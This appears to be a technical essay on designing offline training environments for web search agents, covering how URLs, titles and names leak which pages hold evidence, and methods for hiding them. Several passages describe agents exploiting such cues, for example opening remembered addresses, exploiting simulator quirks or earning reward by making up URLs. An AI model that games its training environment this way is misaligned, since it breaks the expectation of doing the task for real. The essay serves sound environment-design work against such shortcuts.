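Nearly every path is unique, so counting cannot measure what paths reveal. Measuring this requires a predictor that can generalise from one address to another. One example is a URL-only baseline, which is given the URLs in a result list, without titles or snippets, and predicts which are evidence pages.

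Research on classifying pages by their URLs alone is much older than search agents. In *Purely URL-based Topic Classification*, Baykan, Henzinger and colleagues (2009) trained a separate classifier for each topic on pages from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites sorted by subject. Precision was typically around 85%, meaning that about 85% of the pages a classifier assigned to its topic belonged there. The F-measure, which combines precision with recall (the share of a topic's pages that the classifier finds), was typically between 80 and 85 out of 100. An address can also reveal what kind of page it belongs to. When the researchers sorted a small set of university pages into faculty, student, course and project pages, they beat earlier methods by 13.8 points of F-measure.

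Baykan and colleagues note that a filter may need to act before anyone downloads a page, which is one reason they give for ignoring the page's content. An agent choosing from a result list must also decide before opening a page, although it can see a title and a snippet as well as the URL.

In a follow-up, *A comprehensive study of features and algorithms for URL-based topic classification*, Baykan, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) raised precision above 90% by accepting a recall of only 30% to 40%. Some URLs evidently reveal much more than others. An agent could likewise rely on the address when its meaning is obvious and read the snippet when it is not, so an average score may hide questions where the address reveals nearly everything.

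The comparison with search agents has limits. Recognising from its URL that a page is about physics is easier than recognising that it contains a physicist's birthplace. Baykan and colleagues call even identifying the topic very challenging, because topics overlap and URLs contain so little information. But a current language model knows far more names than their classifiers could have learned.

**Labels.** The predictor needs examples of evidence pages and distractors. Developers who write questions from documents usually have a record of which documents they used. *REDSearcher*, for instance, gives a checking model the facts and stored passages behind each question to look for contradictions. The same records could supply the labels. They will miss other pages that contain the same fact, so someone should read a sample of the supposed distractors. The pages that a successful agent opened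 would make worse labels because they would reflect the agent's existing habits.

The distractors should come from search results for the kind of query an agent would write. If the developer drew them at random from millions of pages, the predictor could succeed just by recognising which pages were related to the question.

It is worth building two versions of the predictor, one given only the URLs and one also given the question. The first can learn that certain hosts, page types or address formats tend to hold evidence, and a small classifier that looks at short sequences of characters is enough for this. The second can also match names, and a language model is better suited to it because it might connect "the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" with `Marie_Curie`. But if the language model picks out Gabriel Lippmann's article, it may be using memorized facts about who supervised Curie as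 well as the name in the URL. Comparing its score on URLs with its score on titles alone helps to show whether the URL adds anything.

The developer trains the predictor on some questions and tests it on others. All the results for a question must stay on the same side of the split. *REDSearcher* extracts several questions from each of its graphs of related facts, so different questions can still share an evidence page. If the article on Lippmann is evidence for both a training question and a test question, the predictor can score well by remembering the article's URL. To prevent this, the developer can put questions that share an evidence page on the same side, or drop the overlapping ones from the test set.

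A second test with a purely random split is still useful because an agent also sees the same articles repeatedly in training. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the agent could gain by memorising particular addresses.

**Chance level.** Accuracy is a misleading score here. When only 5% of results are evidence pages, a predictor that labels everything a distractor is right 95% of the time. It is more informative to ask how often the predictor's first choice is an evidence page. In lists of twenty results with one evidence page each, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. With the percentages from the earlier example, a predictor that picks a random Wikipedia result, or any result if the list has none from Wikipedia, would be right about 15% of the time in training and 9% at deployment. (This assumes that each result's host is independent of the others.)

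The order of the results can also reveal the answer, because search engines put relevant pages near the top. The developer should shuffle each list before giving it to the predictor. As a check, the developer can swap the URLs at random within each list and train the predictor again. The score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, the predictor has access to something besides the URLs.

**Reading the score.** A high URL-only score does not by itself show a problem, since much of the information may also be in the title and snippet. The more useful measure is how much the URL adds to them. These scores are invented:

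| Information available to the predictor | First choice correct, training environment | First choice correct, live web |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 5% | 5% |
| Host | 15% | 9% |
| Whole URL | 35% | 20% |
| Title and snippet | 50% | 45% |
| Title, snippet and URL | 58% | 46% |

Adding the URL to the title and snippet improves page choice by 8 percentage points in training but by only 1 point on the live web. The 7-point difference is a rough estimate of how much an agent could gain in choosing training pages by relying on addresses in ways that won't work on the live web. The 35% score for the URL alone would be a much worse estimate, because the title and snippet already contain most of what the URL reveals.

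The live-web column requires someone to label real result lists, which the developer may already have. *REDSearcher*, for instance, records its fine-tuning episodes with a real search engine, so a team that does the same would only need to add the labels.

The baseline measures what information is available, but a trained agent may not use it. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied received the same source tags as the other classifier but barely relied on them. A low score doesn't prove that the addresses are safe, since a stronger model may detect patterns that the predictor missed. Only tests on the trained agent can show whether it relies on addresses.

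### Reasons to keep real addresses

Knowing where a page comes from helps an agent judge whether to believe it. *REDSearcher*'s system prompt includes the instruction "Evaluate source quality", with a preference for reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation and high-quality journalism. An agent can hardly follow that instruction if the addresses it sees are invented.

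*MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by instructing its web agent to check Wikipedia before other websites, and to visit a page with an unhelpful snippet if the URL comes from an authoritative source. Its experiments are about how to distribute tasks among specialised agents, so they provide no evidence that either instruction improves the answers. But an agent that will work under such a prompt has to be able to recognise a Wikipedia address.

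False or unfamiliar addresses can also confuse a model. Hwang and colleagues tested their agent on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks that run local copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The tasks use the sites' real names, but the browser shows local addresses. Language models would infer from the local address that they were not on Reddit and try to go to the real site, which broke the evaluation.

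Hwang and colleagues use software that replaces the local address with the real one before any text reaches the model. A page on the local copy of Wikipedia then appears to be at `en.wikipedia.org`, and the model can reason as if it were on the real site. When the model writes a real address, the software converts it back before passing it to the browser, so the browser stays on the copy. They use seven such pairs of addresses.

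This is the reverse of URL obfuscation, since it gives a simulated page a real address. It shows that a developer can choose the addresses a model sees separately from the ones its tools use, and that the address a model sees affects its behavior. However, the evidence comes from failures the researchers observed. They removed three other parts of the system one at a time, which lowered the success rate by 7.6 to 17.6 percentage points, but they did not test the agent without the address replacement, so they did not measure how much it improved the results. They also did no training, so the work does not show whether an agent would learn a shortcut from real addresses.

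A compromise is to show the model the URL and warn against relying on it too much. *Organize the Web* (2025) uses a language model to sort web pages by topic and format, and its prompt includes the URL and the page text. The instructions say that the URL may help, but warn against relying on simple patterns in it. For example, `/blog/` can appear in the address of a company announcement as well as a blog post. However, similar warnings had little effect on the models tested by Song and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the reward would also keep encouraging the behaviour that the prompt discouraged.

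### Deciding what to hide

A URL's host can help an agent decide which of two conflicting pages to trust. It can also show where the question writers tended to find their facts, but that information is useless outside the training environment.

Many offline environments give an agent little practice in judging which sources are reliable. Wikipedia articles seldom contradict one another on simple facts such as a birthplace, and *REDSearcher* discards questions that have several plausible answers or that clearly contradict the evidence behind them. An agent in such an environment will rarely earn a reward by choosing the more trustworthy of two pages that disagree, so hiding the hosts removes little of this practice. Hiding them might still weaken what the model learned about sources before search training, but no experiment has tested this. A developer who wants the agent to weigh sources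 could add separate tasks with conflicting pages and real addresses, where reliability affects the reward.

A reasonable rule is to hide a cue when it predicts evidence much better in training than it will at deployment, and to keep it when it predicts about equally well in both. There is no established threshold for "much better". In the earlier example, the odds ratios are 21 in training and 2.25 at deployment, a difference large enough to clearly justify hiding the cue. If they were 3 and 2.25, the risk of confusing the agent with invented addresses might outweigh the benefit.

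The rule applies to each part of the URL separately. If matching an entity's name in the path is about as useful on the live web as in training, the developer can replace the host and leave the name. If it is much less useful on the live web, hiding the path will help only if the developer also deals with the title. A cue that is stronger at deployment than in training should stay visible. For example, a company's own website may be the best place to find its annual report, even if the training questions never ask for one.

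What to hide also depends on where the agent will search. If it will answer questions only from Wikipedia, Wikipedia's hosts and page names will be as informative in use as they are in training, so there is no reason to hide them. If it will search company filings or local news, a habit of looking for Wikipedia pages could hurt its performance. When the developer doesn't know how people will use the agent, it makes sense to estimate the odds ratio for several likely uses and give the most weight to those where the habit would hurt performance most.

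Instead of hiding addresses, the developer can change the collection. In the example, adding or swapping distractors until 80% of them come from Wikipedia, up from 30%, lowers the odds ratio from 21 to 2.25. A Wikipedia result is then only about 2.2 times as likely as any other to be an evidence page, which is similar to deployment. Song and colleagues' experiment with Amazon gives this approach some support, since the models' preference almost disappeared after balanced training. The agent would still see real addresses, but about 81% of its results would be Wikipedia articles, so it would get less practice on other kinds of page.

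The developer could instead write more questions about facts found outside Wikipedia, until only about 49% of evidence pages come from it. This would have the same effect on the odds ratio and give the agent more varied practice. But it would take more work than replacing the addresses, because each new question needs evidence from other sites and has to pass the same checks as the rest. Replacing the addresses also leaves the questions and page texts unchanged.

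## Replacing URLs with templates, codes or model-written addresses

A visit tool needs an address to open a page, so a developer who hides the real URL has to replace it with something else, such as a number, a scrambled code, an address built from a template, or one that a language model writes. These substitutes hide different amounts of information, and each can give the agent a new shortcut.

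### REDSearcher's pipeline

*REDSearcher* describes its method only briefly. The simulated environment contains tens of millions of documents, a mix of Wikipedia articles and saved web pages. The developers built a library of URL templates, which are address patterns with slots to fill, and sorted them by the subject area of the entity, such as films or politicians. A language model uses each entity's snippet to assign it to a subject area, and the pipeline then samples a synthetic URL from the templates for that area.

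The article on Gabriel Lippmann from the invented episode can serve as an example. Its snippet describes a physicist with a Nobel Prize, so the language model might choose the domain "scientist". Suppose the library had these templates for scientists:

- `www.physicslives.example/people/{name}`
- `archive.sciencehall.example/biography/{number}`

The pipeline might pick the one with the number and show the agent `archive.sciencehall.example/biography/482913`. (Internet standards reserve the ending `.example` for illustrations, so no real site uses these addresses. An actual library would want more ordinary endings.)

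*REDSearcher* does not list its templates or give the number of templates or domains. A template with a `{name}` slot hides a page's source but reveals its subject, while one with a `{number}` slot hides both. Either kind would fit the stated aim of avoiding bias from Wikipedia's URL patterns. It is unclear whether the pipeline rewrites the URLs of saved web pages or only those of Wikipedia articles. The phrase "each entity" weakly suggests only Wikipedia articles, since it fits encyclopedia articles better than shop pages or news stories. The paper also does not specify whether a page keeps its synthetic URL throughout training or gets a new one each time it appears.

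*REDSearcher* does not report an ablation of URL obfuscation, which would remove the step to measure how much it contributed. It does report an ablation of mid-training, the phase before fine-tuning on recorded episodes. The stages of that phase raised the average score on four benchmarks from 42.81 to 47.39. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 51.3, but the results don't show whether URL obfuscation helped. The final training run may not have used the rewritten URLs, because the paper describes reinforcement learning as interaction with real environments and presents the simulator as an aid to early experiments.

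During reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls per question also fell from 100.6 to 90.1. *REDSearcher* interprets this as a sign of more efficient search. An agent that had learned to open pages from remembered addresses would also make fewer calls, so the drop is consistent with both explanations.

### Numbers and codes

The following table shows what an agent might see for the same page under four methods. All the substitutes are invented.

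| Method | Address of Gabriel Lippmann's article |
|---|---|
| None | `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Gabriel_Lippmann` |
| Opaque identifier | `48213977` |
| Salted hash | `pages.example/9f3ac07b51e2` |
| Template | `archive.sciencehall.example/biography/482913` |
| Written by a language model | `www.lightandlens.example/features/colour-without-pigment` |

An opaque identifier is an address or number that carries no readable information about the page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses document numbers in a benchmark for search agents with 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Agents cite the supporting documents by number in their answers. GPT-5 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with the better of two search methods, so citing documents by number evidently does not hinder a strong model much. However, the search tool in the main experiments returned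 the first 512 tokens of each document, so the agents did not have to choose a page from a short snippet and copy its number into a visit tool.

A number gives an agent no information about a page if the developer assigns it at random, but numbering pages in the order they arrive is riskier. Chen and colleagues gathered evidence documents first, about six per question, and then collected distractors through web searches. If a developer numbered such a collection in order of arrival, its roughly 5,000 evidence documents would have the lowest numbers, and an agent could do very well by opening only low-numbered documents. The developer can prevent this by shuffling the numbers once.

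A salted hash turns the page's original identifier into a code. A hash function converts any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but working backwards from the string to the text is not feasible. The salt is extra text that the developer adds to the identifier before hashing and keeps secret.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy benchmark in which an agent reads a private fact about a user on one website, then visits a second website where its choices may give the fact away. The researchers wanted agents to learn the fact only by reading the page, so they replaced it in the page's URL with the first 12 characters of a salted hash. The rest of the path still names the page in readable form. They did not run the benchmark with readable URLs for comparison, so they did not measure how much this step helped.

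Without a salt, anyone who knew the method could compute the code for a page they had guessed. *REDSearcher*'s simulated environment includes a Python tool, so an agent in a similar environment with unsalted codes could hash `Gabriel_Lippmann` and open the article without searching for it. An agent is unlikely to discover this, but adding a salt takes almost no effort.

Shortening a hash creates a small risk that two pages will get the same code. A code of $L$ hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) has $16^L$ possible values. Among $n$ pages there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has the same code with probability $1/16^L$, so the expected number of collisions is

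$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2 \cdot 16^L}$$

For 30 million pages, this gives:

| Code length | Possible codes | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 105,000 |
| 12 characters | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.6 |
| 16 characters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.00002 |

Twelve characters are enough for Shahriar and colleagues, whose scenarios have at most eight possible facts each. In a collection of 30 million pages, codes of this length would have about an 80% chance of at least one collision. One or two pairs of pages with the same code would hardly affect training, but the developer can easily avoid them by using 16 characters or checking for duplicates.

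### Templates

Templates look more like the addresses an agent will see on the live web, but they take more work. To assign domains to 30 million pages from 150-token snippets, a language model has to read 4.5 billion tokens, though it only has to write a word or two per page. For Wikipedia articles, the developer could take the domain from Wikidata, which records that Lippmann was a physicist. Saved web pages usually have no such record, so they would still need the model.

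The model will sometimes choose the wrong domain, especially when the snippet is short or ambiguous. A few mistakes probably do little harm, since real sites also publish pages on unexpected subjects. Inconsistent domains would be worse. If the snippet depends on the agent's query and the pipeline chooses the domain again for every search, the same article could appear under a scientist's address in one list of results and an inventor's address in the next. Assigning the domain once, from a fixed piece of the page's text, avoids this.

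Templates can also produce far more collisions than hashes. If 200 templates share 30 million pages equally and each address ends in a random six-digit number, each template covers 150,000 pages with only a million possible endings. That gives about 11,000 collisions per template and more than two million in total. The developer can prevent them by drawing the numbers without repeats within each template. Templates that keep the page's name also need checking, because "Mercury (element)" and "Mercury (planet)" become identical if the template drops the words in brackets.

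The methods can be combined. An address such as `archive.sciencehall.example/biography/9f3ac07b51e2` has a realistic host and a path that hides the name, and the code at the end makes collisions very unlikely.

### Addresses written by a language model

A language model could also write an address for each page from scratch. For a fixed collection, it would do this once per page, and the environment would store the address. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, goes further by training a language model to imitate seven kinds of environment, including a web search engine. When an agent sends a query, the model writes the list of results, including the URLs, and when the agent asks for a page, the model writes the page. The results need not come from any collection of documents.

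*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how the simulator's response to a single search changed during training. After 100 steps, the response included an IMDb address with a made-up identifier, `tt2333444`. After 200 steps, the identifier was `tt2988794`, and the sources appeared in a more natural order, with Wikipedia first. The paper presents this as growing realism, which was its aim, but the real host names and Wikipedia's position at the top are cues that a developer may want to remove. The change of identifier also shows why developers need to store a model-written address if it is to stay the same.

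Agents can still learn useful skills from simulated search. The Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, and trained an agent in them. The agent's score on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect tables of facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same starting model reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine.

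We can't tell whether the model-written URLs contributed to this result, because the researchers also instructed the simulator to leave complete answers out of the snippets so that the agent had to open pages. Agents trained in the simulator went from 2.5 to 4.0 page extractions per question, while those trained on the live web fell to 1.5. Leaving answers out of the snippets could explain much of the difference in scores.

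In a separate experiment on tool use, *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that its agents' better results on real benchmarks eliminate the concern that they exploited quirks of the simulator. These results don't eliminate it, because an agent can learn a useful skill and a simulator quirk in the same training run. Good results on real tasks show that the skill outweighed any harm from the quirk, but the agent might have done even better without the quirk. The same reasoning applies to any environment with substitute URLs.

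Simulating a search engine is also difficult. Search had the lowest scores of the seven environments, with a best result of 37.8 out of 100 for fidelity to the real responses, compared with 70.1 for tool calls. These scores cover the whole response, so they do not measure how realistic the URLs were.

A model that writes addresses freely may imitate news sites, which often include a shortened headline in the path. It could then give Lippmann's article the path `/physicist-born-in-luxembourg`, which reveals the answer to the question in the invented episode. It might also choose a real host. If the text of a Wikipedia article appeared under a well-known newspaper's address, the agent would get a false impression of what that newspaper publishes. A filter can reject addresses that contain words from the page's title, match a stored answer or use a host from a list of real sites. It will miss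 paraphrases, so the developer should also read a sample of the addresses.

No published experiment compares the four methods in training. The ratings below follow from how they work.

| Method | What it reveals | Realism | Cost | Does a page keep its address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque identifier | Nothing, if shuffled | Low | Very low | Yes, if the numbers stay fixed |
| Salted hash | Nothing, if the salt stays secret | Fairly low | Very low | Yes, until the salt changes |
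| Template | The domain, and the subject if the path keeps the name | Moderate to high | A model or database has to label each page | Only if the pipeline stores its choice |
| Written by a language model | Anything the model includes | Potentially the highest | A model writes each address, and a filter checks it | Only if the pipeline stores it |

A salted hash is a sensible choice for a first experiment because little can go wrong. Templates make more sense when the agent will later work with real URLs and the developer wants it to practise with similar ones. Letting a model write every address adds variety, but the developer can get much of that variety from a large template library without having to check what the model has revealed in the addresses.

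### Keeping the addresses consistent

The environment needs a one-to-one map between original and substitute addresses, at least within an episode. If one page had two addresses, an agent could waste steps by opening it twice. If two pages shared an address, the visit tool could return the wrong page.

The map between original and substitute addresses has to work in both directions, as in the software that Hwang and colleagues used to disguise their local copies of websites. The environment replaces every original address before the agent sees it, and restores it when the agent calls the visit tool. Shahriar and colleagues' server does the reverse lookup by hashing each possible fact until one matches the code. This would be far too slow with 30 million pages, so a large environment needs to store the map as a table.

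If a second model summarises opened pages, URLs should be replaced before the pages are passed to it. If its input contains `en.wikipedia.org`, the summary may include "according to Wikipedia", which a program that looks for URLs will not catch.

When an opened page links to another page, as Marie Curie's article might link to Gabriel Lippmann's, the link needs the same substitute that the search results use for that page. The program can miss some links because Wikipedia addresses come in several forms. A link may contain only `/wiki/Gabriel_Lippmann`, use percent codes for accented letters, point to a section of the article or lead to the mobile site. The program should convert all of these to one standard form before it looks them up. It should also check references to archived copies of web pages, whose addresses often contain the full original address.

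Some links lead to pages outside the collection, which have no substitute addresses. Keeping their original addresses would show the agent where the page came from. The developer could replace them with addresses that return an error, but then the agent would waste steps on links that never work. Removing the address and keeping the link text is usually simpler.

Several Wikipedia addresses can lead to the same article. For example, `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Madame_Curie` redirects to Marie Curie's article. The environment should follow redirects first, then assign one substitute to the final page.

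The same article can also enter a mixed collection more than once. For example, some of the pages that *REDSearcher*'s developers saved while writing questions could themselves be Wikipedia articles. If the pipeline gave the two copies different synthetic URLs, the agent might see nearly identical text under two addresses. The duplication would suggest that someone had opened the article while writing a question, which makes it more likely to contain evidence. The pipeline should merge duplicates before it replaces the addresses, while the copies still share a real URL and are easy to match.

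**Copying errors.** An agent has to copy an address exactly to open a page, and models sometimes fail to. Shahriar and colleagues put identifiers in the URL's path because some models leave out the query string, the part after the question mark. Models can also invent addresses. When Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to find web pages that supported known answers, they had to drop 137 of 1,142 questions because at least one of the URLs could not be retrieved. They attribute this to both invented URLs and download problems, so the share of invented ones is unknown.

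Even a low rate of copying errors can affect many long episodes. If an agent miscopied 1% of addresses and opened 50 pages per episode, about 40% of its episodes would include at least one failed visit. *REDSearcher* excludes attempts with frequent tool failures from its updates, so an address format that is hard to copy could also reduce usable training data.

A miscopied address should return an error instead of opening a different page. Short numbers are easier to copy than longer codes, but a miscopied one is more likely to open another page, which makes the mistake harder to notice. If 30 million pages use eight-digit numbers, of which there are 100 million, a wrong number has a 30% chance of belonging to another page. With 12-character codes, the chance is about one in nine million.

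The visit tool can safely ignore differences such as a missing `https://` or a slash at the end. It should not open the page with the most similar address, because an agent could then reach pages by guessing approximate addresses. Shahriar and colleagues return an error for any unknown code. The problem is harder when a language model writes the pages, because the model may return a plausible page for an invented address. The agent could then earn a reward for making up URLs.

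### Cues that the replacement can create

URL obfuscation can introduce cues of its own. The problems below are inferences from how the methods work, and no published experiment shows how much they affect a search agent.

A template chosen by domain still reveals the domain. If 20 domains are equally common, the template provides $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Identifying one page among 30 million takes about 24.8 bits. The template reveals less when some domains are more common than others. If half of all pages are about people and the other 19 domains share the rest equally, it provides about 3.1 bits on average.

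The agent could often get the same information from the snippet, since *REDSearcher*'s pipeline uses the snippet to assign the domain. But with the template, the agent can get it without reading the snippet. If the question writers tend to choose facts about people, the agent may learn to open any page whose address looks like a biography site's.

The developer can weaken this cue by adding general templates, such as `/articles/{number}`, that any page may use. If half of the pages in the example with 20 equal domains use general templates, the average falls from 4.3 to about 2.2 bits. Choosing every template at random would remove the cue, but it would also put biographies on recipe sites. Some connection between host and subject is realistic, so the developer needs to remove it only if it predicts evidence much better in training than on the live web.

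Replacing the addresses of only the Wikipedia pages is a more serious mistake. The odds ratio for Wikipedia pages was 21 in the earlier example, and it stays at 21 for an agent that can recognise synthetic addresses. Synthetic addresses may be easy to recognise because they lack the dates, tracking codes or file endings that real ones often contain.

The remedy is to put every page through the same process, whatever its source. The domain can still reveal something about the source if the two parts of the collection cover different subjects. Suppose 60% of the Wikipedia articles are about people, compared with 20% of the other pages. The odds that a page comes from Wikipedia are then six times as high if its address looks like a biography's as if it doesn't. Rerunning the URL-only baseline on the rewritten addresses would show whether this remaining information helps predict evidence.

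A small set of templates is also easy to memorise. Each update in *REDSearcher* uses 32 questions with 16 attempts each, and an attempt averages 90 to 100 tool calls. If half of these calls are searches that return ten results each, the agent sees about 240,000 addresses per update. With 200 templates, each one would appear about 1,200 times before the model's first update. If some templates happen to be used more often for evidence pages, the agent has many chances to learn which ones.

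To avoid this, the developer can generate templates from combinations of parts instead of writing millions by hand. Combining 500 first words, 500 second words and 8 endings gives two million host names, and 40 path styles raise the number of possible patterns to 80 million. Some hosts should appear more often than others, as they do on the real web. The developer should also keep some templates out of training to test the agent on later.

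### Changing the addresses during training

Varying the templates is a form of domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which "domain" means the simulated setting. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated images. The images did not look realistic, but features such as textures, lighting and camera position changed at random, so the network could not rely on particular values of these features. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

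Replacing URLs addresses a problem that Xingyou Song and colleagues described in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An agent can come to associate reward with something it observes that has no effect on the task. In one example, an agent playing the video game *Sonic* paid attention to the timer and the background scenery because both changed as it made progress. Song and colleagues studied the problem by changing what agents observed while keeping the task the same. Replacing URLs likewise changes what the agent observes while keeping the pages and questions the same.

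The GRPO formula given earlier shows why random addresses should help. The push towards a habit depends on the covariance between reward and choice, where the choice here is to open a page on host X. If the environment assigns hosts to pages at random, host X may belong to an evidence page on one question, which makes the covariance positive, and to a distractor on another, which makes it negative. If the agent starts with no preference among the hosts, these effects average out to zero over all possible assignments. The host can still be correlated with reward within a single question, but the sign of that correlation is no longer consistent across questions.

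Replacing URLs works less well if the developer assigns the new addresses once and never changes them. When several questions share an evidence page, the agent would repeatedly earn rewards after visiting the same address, and could learn to recognise it even if it were a meaningless code.

If the environment assigns new addresses for each attempt, addresses the agent remembers from earlier attempts will almost never work. The environment can start every attempt with an empty table and invent an address whenever a new page appears in a search result or a link, so it doesn't need to rebuild a table of 30 million pages. An attempt with 50 searches and ten results per search would need at most about 500 entries, plus any links. For 1,000 entries, six-character hexadecimal codes give about 0.03 expected collisions, and the environment can draw again when one occurs. Such short codes are also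 much easier for the agent to copy. The developer should store the random seed with each attempt to be able to reconstruct what the agent saw.

Domain randomisation assumes that the varied feature is irrelevant to the task. This is reasonable for the colour of a table in a robot's camera image, but less so for a web address, which can help an agent decide whether to trust a page. An agent trained only on random hostnames is rewarded for ignoring them, and it may keep ignoring them when they matter.

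One response is to keep real addresses in some training episodes. This may not work if those episodes come from the same offline collection. A language model can easily tell `en.wikipedia.org` from an invented host, so it could learn to favour Wikipedia when it sees the real address and read the snippets otherwise. The episodes with real addresses should therefore come from a setting where hosts are about as informative as they will be once the agent is deployed, such as Li and colleagues' final training run on the live web.

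## Hiding names in titles and text, and limiting which pages can be opened

Replacing a page's address leaves its title as it was. Suppose an environment uses salted hashes and shows the agent this result:

| Title | URL | Snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Lippmann | `pages.example/9f3ac07b51e2` | Gabriel Lippmann was a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1908 ... |

The name is in the title and again at the start of the snippet. If the agent comes to the article from Marie Curie's page, the link also reads "Gabriel Lippmann". An agent that chooses pages by name can work almost as before, and one that guesses answers from result lists can still guess from the titles.

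A name also lets the agent use what the model already knows, such as Lippmann's birthplace. *REDSearcher* filters out questions that a model can answer without tools, but this solves only part of the problem, because a model can fail a question and still know most of the facts behind it. Suppose each question needs four facts and the model has a 70% chance of knowing each one, independently of the others. It knows all four facts for 24% of the questions, and the filter removes those. For the remaining questions, it still knows 2.4 of the four facts on average.

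Relying on memory is sensible when the memory is right, but the habit will hurt the agent on obscure or recent subjects. A developer can discourage it by changing the names throughout the collection. To stop the agent from typing in addresses, the developer needs to restrict which pages the visit tool can open.

### Anonymised news stories

Researchers ran into the problem with names before search agents existed. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann and colleagues made reading tests from CNN and Daily Mail stories by blanking out one entity in a summary bullet point and asking a model to fill the gap. A model could often do this from general knowledge. For example, in a headline about a food that helps fight some disease, the missing word is very likely to be "cancer".

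The researchers therefore replaced the entities in each story and question with numbered markers such as `@entity7`. They gave all mentions of one entity the same marker and changed the numbers each time a model saw the example. A model could learn nothing lasting about `@entity7`, because it might stand for a politician in one story and a city in the next. Assigning new URLs for each attempt works on the same principle.

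Giving all mentions of an entity one marker requires a program that works out which words refer to the same thing, a task called coreference resolution. Such programs make mistakes. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand. They found coreference errors in 8 and judged another 17 to be ambiguous or very hard even for people. Anonymisation removes information that readers use, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a place, though it does not explain the difficulty of all 17.

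Numbered markers would work poorly for training a search agent, because the agent has to practise writing queries like those it will write on the live web, and those contain names. Current work mostly uses invented names instead.

### Renaming one passage

This short passage about Marie Curie shows what consistent renaming involves:

> Marie Curie (born Maria Skłodowska in Warsaw in 1867) studied in Paris, where Gabriel Lippmann supervised her doctorate. In 1903 she became the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Madame Curie shared it with her husband Pierre and with Henri Becquerel. She named polonium after Poland.

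Searching for "Marie Curie" and replacing it would leave "Maria Skłodowska" and "Madame Curie" in the text. The developer first needs a table that covers every form of every name:

| Original | Replacement | What the replacement preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, Madame Curie | Elna Vostrik, Madame Vostrik | Both forms refer to one person |
| Maria Skłodowska | Elnara Toskova | She had a different name at birth |
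| Pierre | Dorin | His full name becomes Dorin Vostrik, so the couple share a surname |
| Gabriel Lippmann, Henri Becquerel | Odrec Hallam, Ivo Tarlin | They are two different men |
| Warsaw, Paris | Merrinsk, Quillonne | She moved from one city to another |
| Poland, polonium | Velmia, velmium | The element's name comes from the country's |
| Nobel Prize | Orvane Prize | The question can still refer to the prize |
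| 1867, 1903 | 1907, 1943 | Adding 40 years to both dates keeps her age the same |

The passage becomes:

> Elna Vostrik (born Elnara Toskova in Merrinsk in 1907) studied in Quillonne, where Odrec Hallam supervised her doctorate. In 1943 she became the first woman to win an Orvane Prize. Madame Vostrik shared it with her husband Dorin and with Ivo Tarlin. She named velmium after Velmia.

The pronouns stay because changing them to "they" would make it unclear who shared the prize with whom. "Elna" should therefore read as a woman's name, or an agent might think "she" refers to the wrong person.

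A model can probably still identify her, because few people fit the description of a woman who shared a science prize with her husband and a third person, was the first woman to win it, and named an element after a country. It can then work out that Odrec Hallam is Gabriel Lippmann, who was born in Luxembourg. But if the collection calls Luxembourg "Sarnost", the model still has to find that name to answer correctly. So renaming the answer offers some protection even when the agent recognises the people.

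This doesn't protect answers that aren't names. Because both dates moved by 40 years, Vostrik won the prize at the same age as Curie. An agent that recognises Curie can answer a question about that age from memory. The developer could change the interval, but would then also have to change the article on the prize, the husband's biography and any page that lists her age. At some point it becomes easier to invent the facts too.

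Names have to be replaced in the question and the stored answer as well as in the articles. The invented question from the start becomes "In which country was the doctoral adviser of the first woman to win an Orvane Prize born?", and the stored answer becomes "Sarnost". URL templates that include the page's name have to use the new name.

The search index should also be built from the renamed text. If it still contained the original words, a search for "Marie Curie" would return the article on Elna Vostrik and reveal who she was. Image captions and the titles of cited books can also reveal her identity.

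Replacing every match for a name with the same substitute causes errors. "Paris" can mean a city in France, a city in Texas or a figure in Greek myth, and each needs its own substitute. Wikipedia's links help by identifying which article a name refers to, but editors usually link only some of the mentions. Even if the program misses only 2% of mentions, a long article with 40 mentions of its subject has about a 55% chance of keeping at least one. A single leftover "Curie" next to the substitute "Vostrik" may be enough for the agent to recognise her.

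### Invented names and invented facts

A developer who generates the text doesn't have to search it for names, because the program can record where it puts them. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses this to build two parallel collections of documents, one about real entities and one about invented ones. It tracks the references to entities in each synthetic document, then replaces them with real names to produce its counterpart. The two versions have the same structure and require the same reasoning, so differences in writing style should not affect the comparison.

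This design is meant for evaluation. If a model hypothetically scored 62% with the real names and 50% with the invented ones, the 12-point difference would be an estimate of how much its prior knowledge of the real world had helped. In a search environment, the agent could still match names in both versions, because "Elna Vostrik" in one page's text leads to the page titled "Elna Vostrik" just as reliably as "Marie Curie" leads to hers. Renaming therefore removes the benefit of prior knowledge about a name but not the name's use as a label, so the comparison separates the two.

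Zhang and colleagues also invent the facts in their environment, SearchGym, and use them for training. A program fills a graph with fictional people, companies, universities and places that have names such as "Jackerimu Bellator" and "Ysox Vorpa". A language model then writes a Wikipedia-style document for each of about 3,600 entities. Each document has its own URL, and the agent has separate tools for searching and opening pages.

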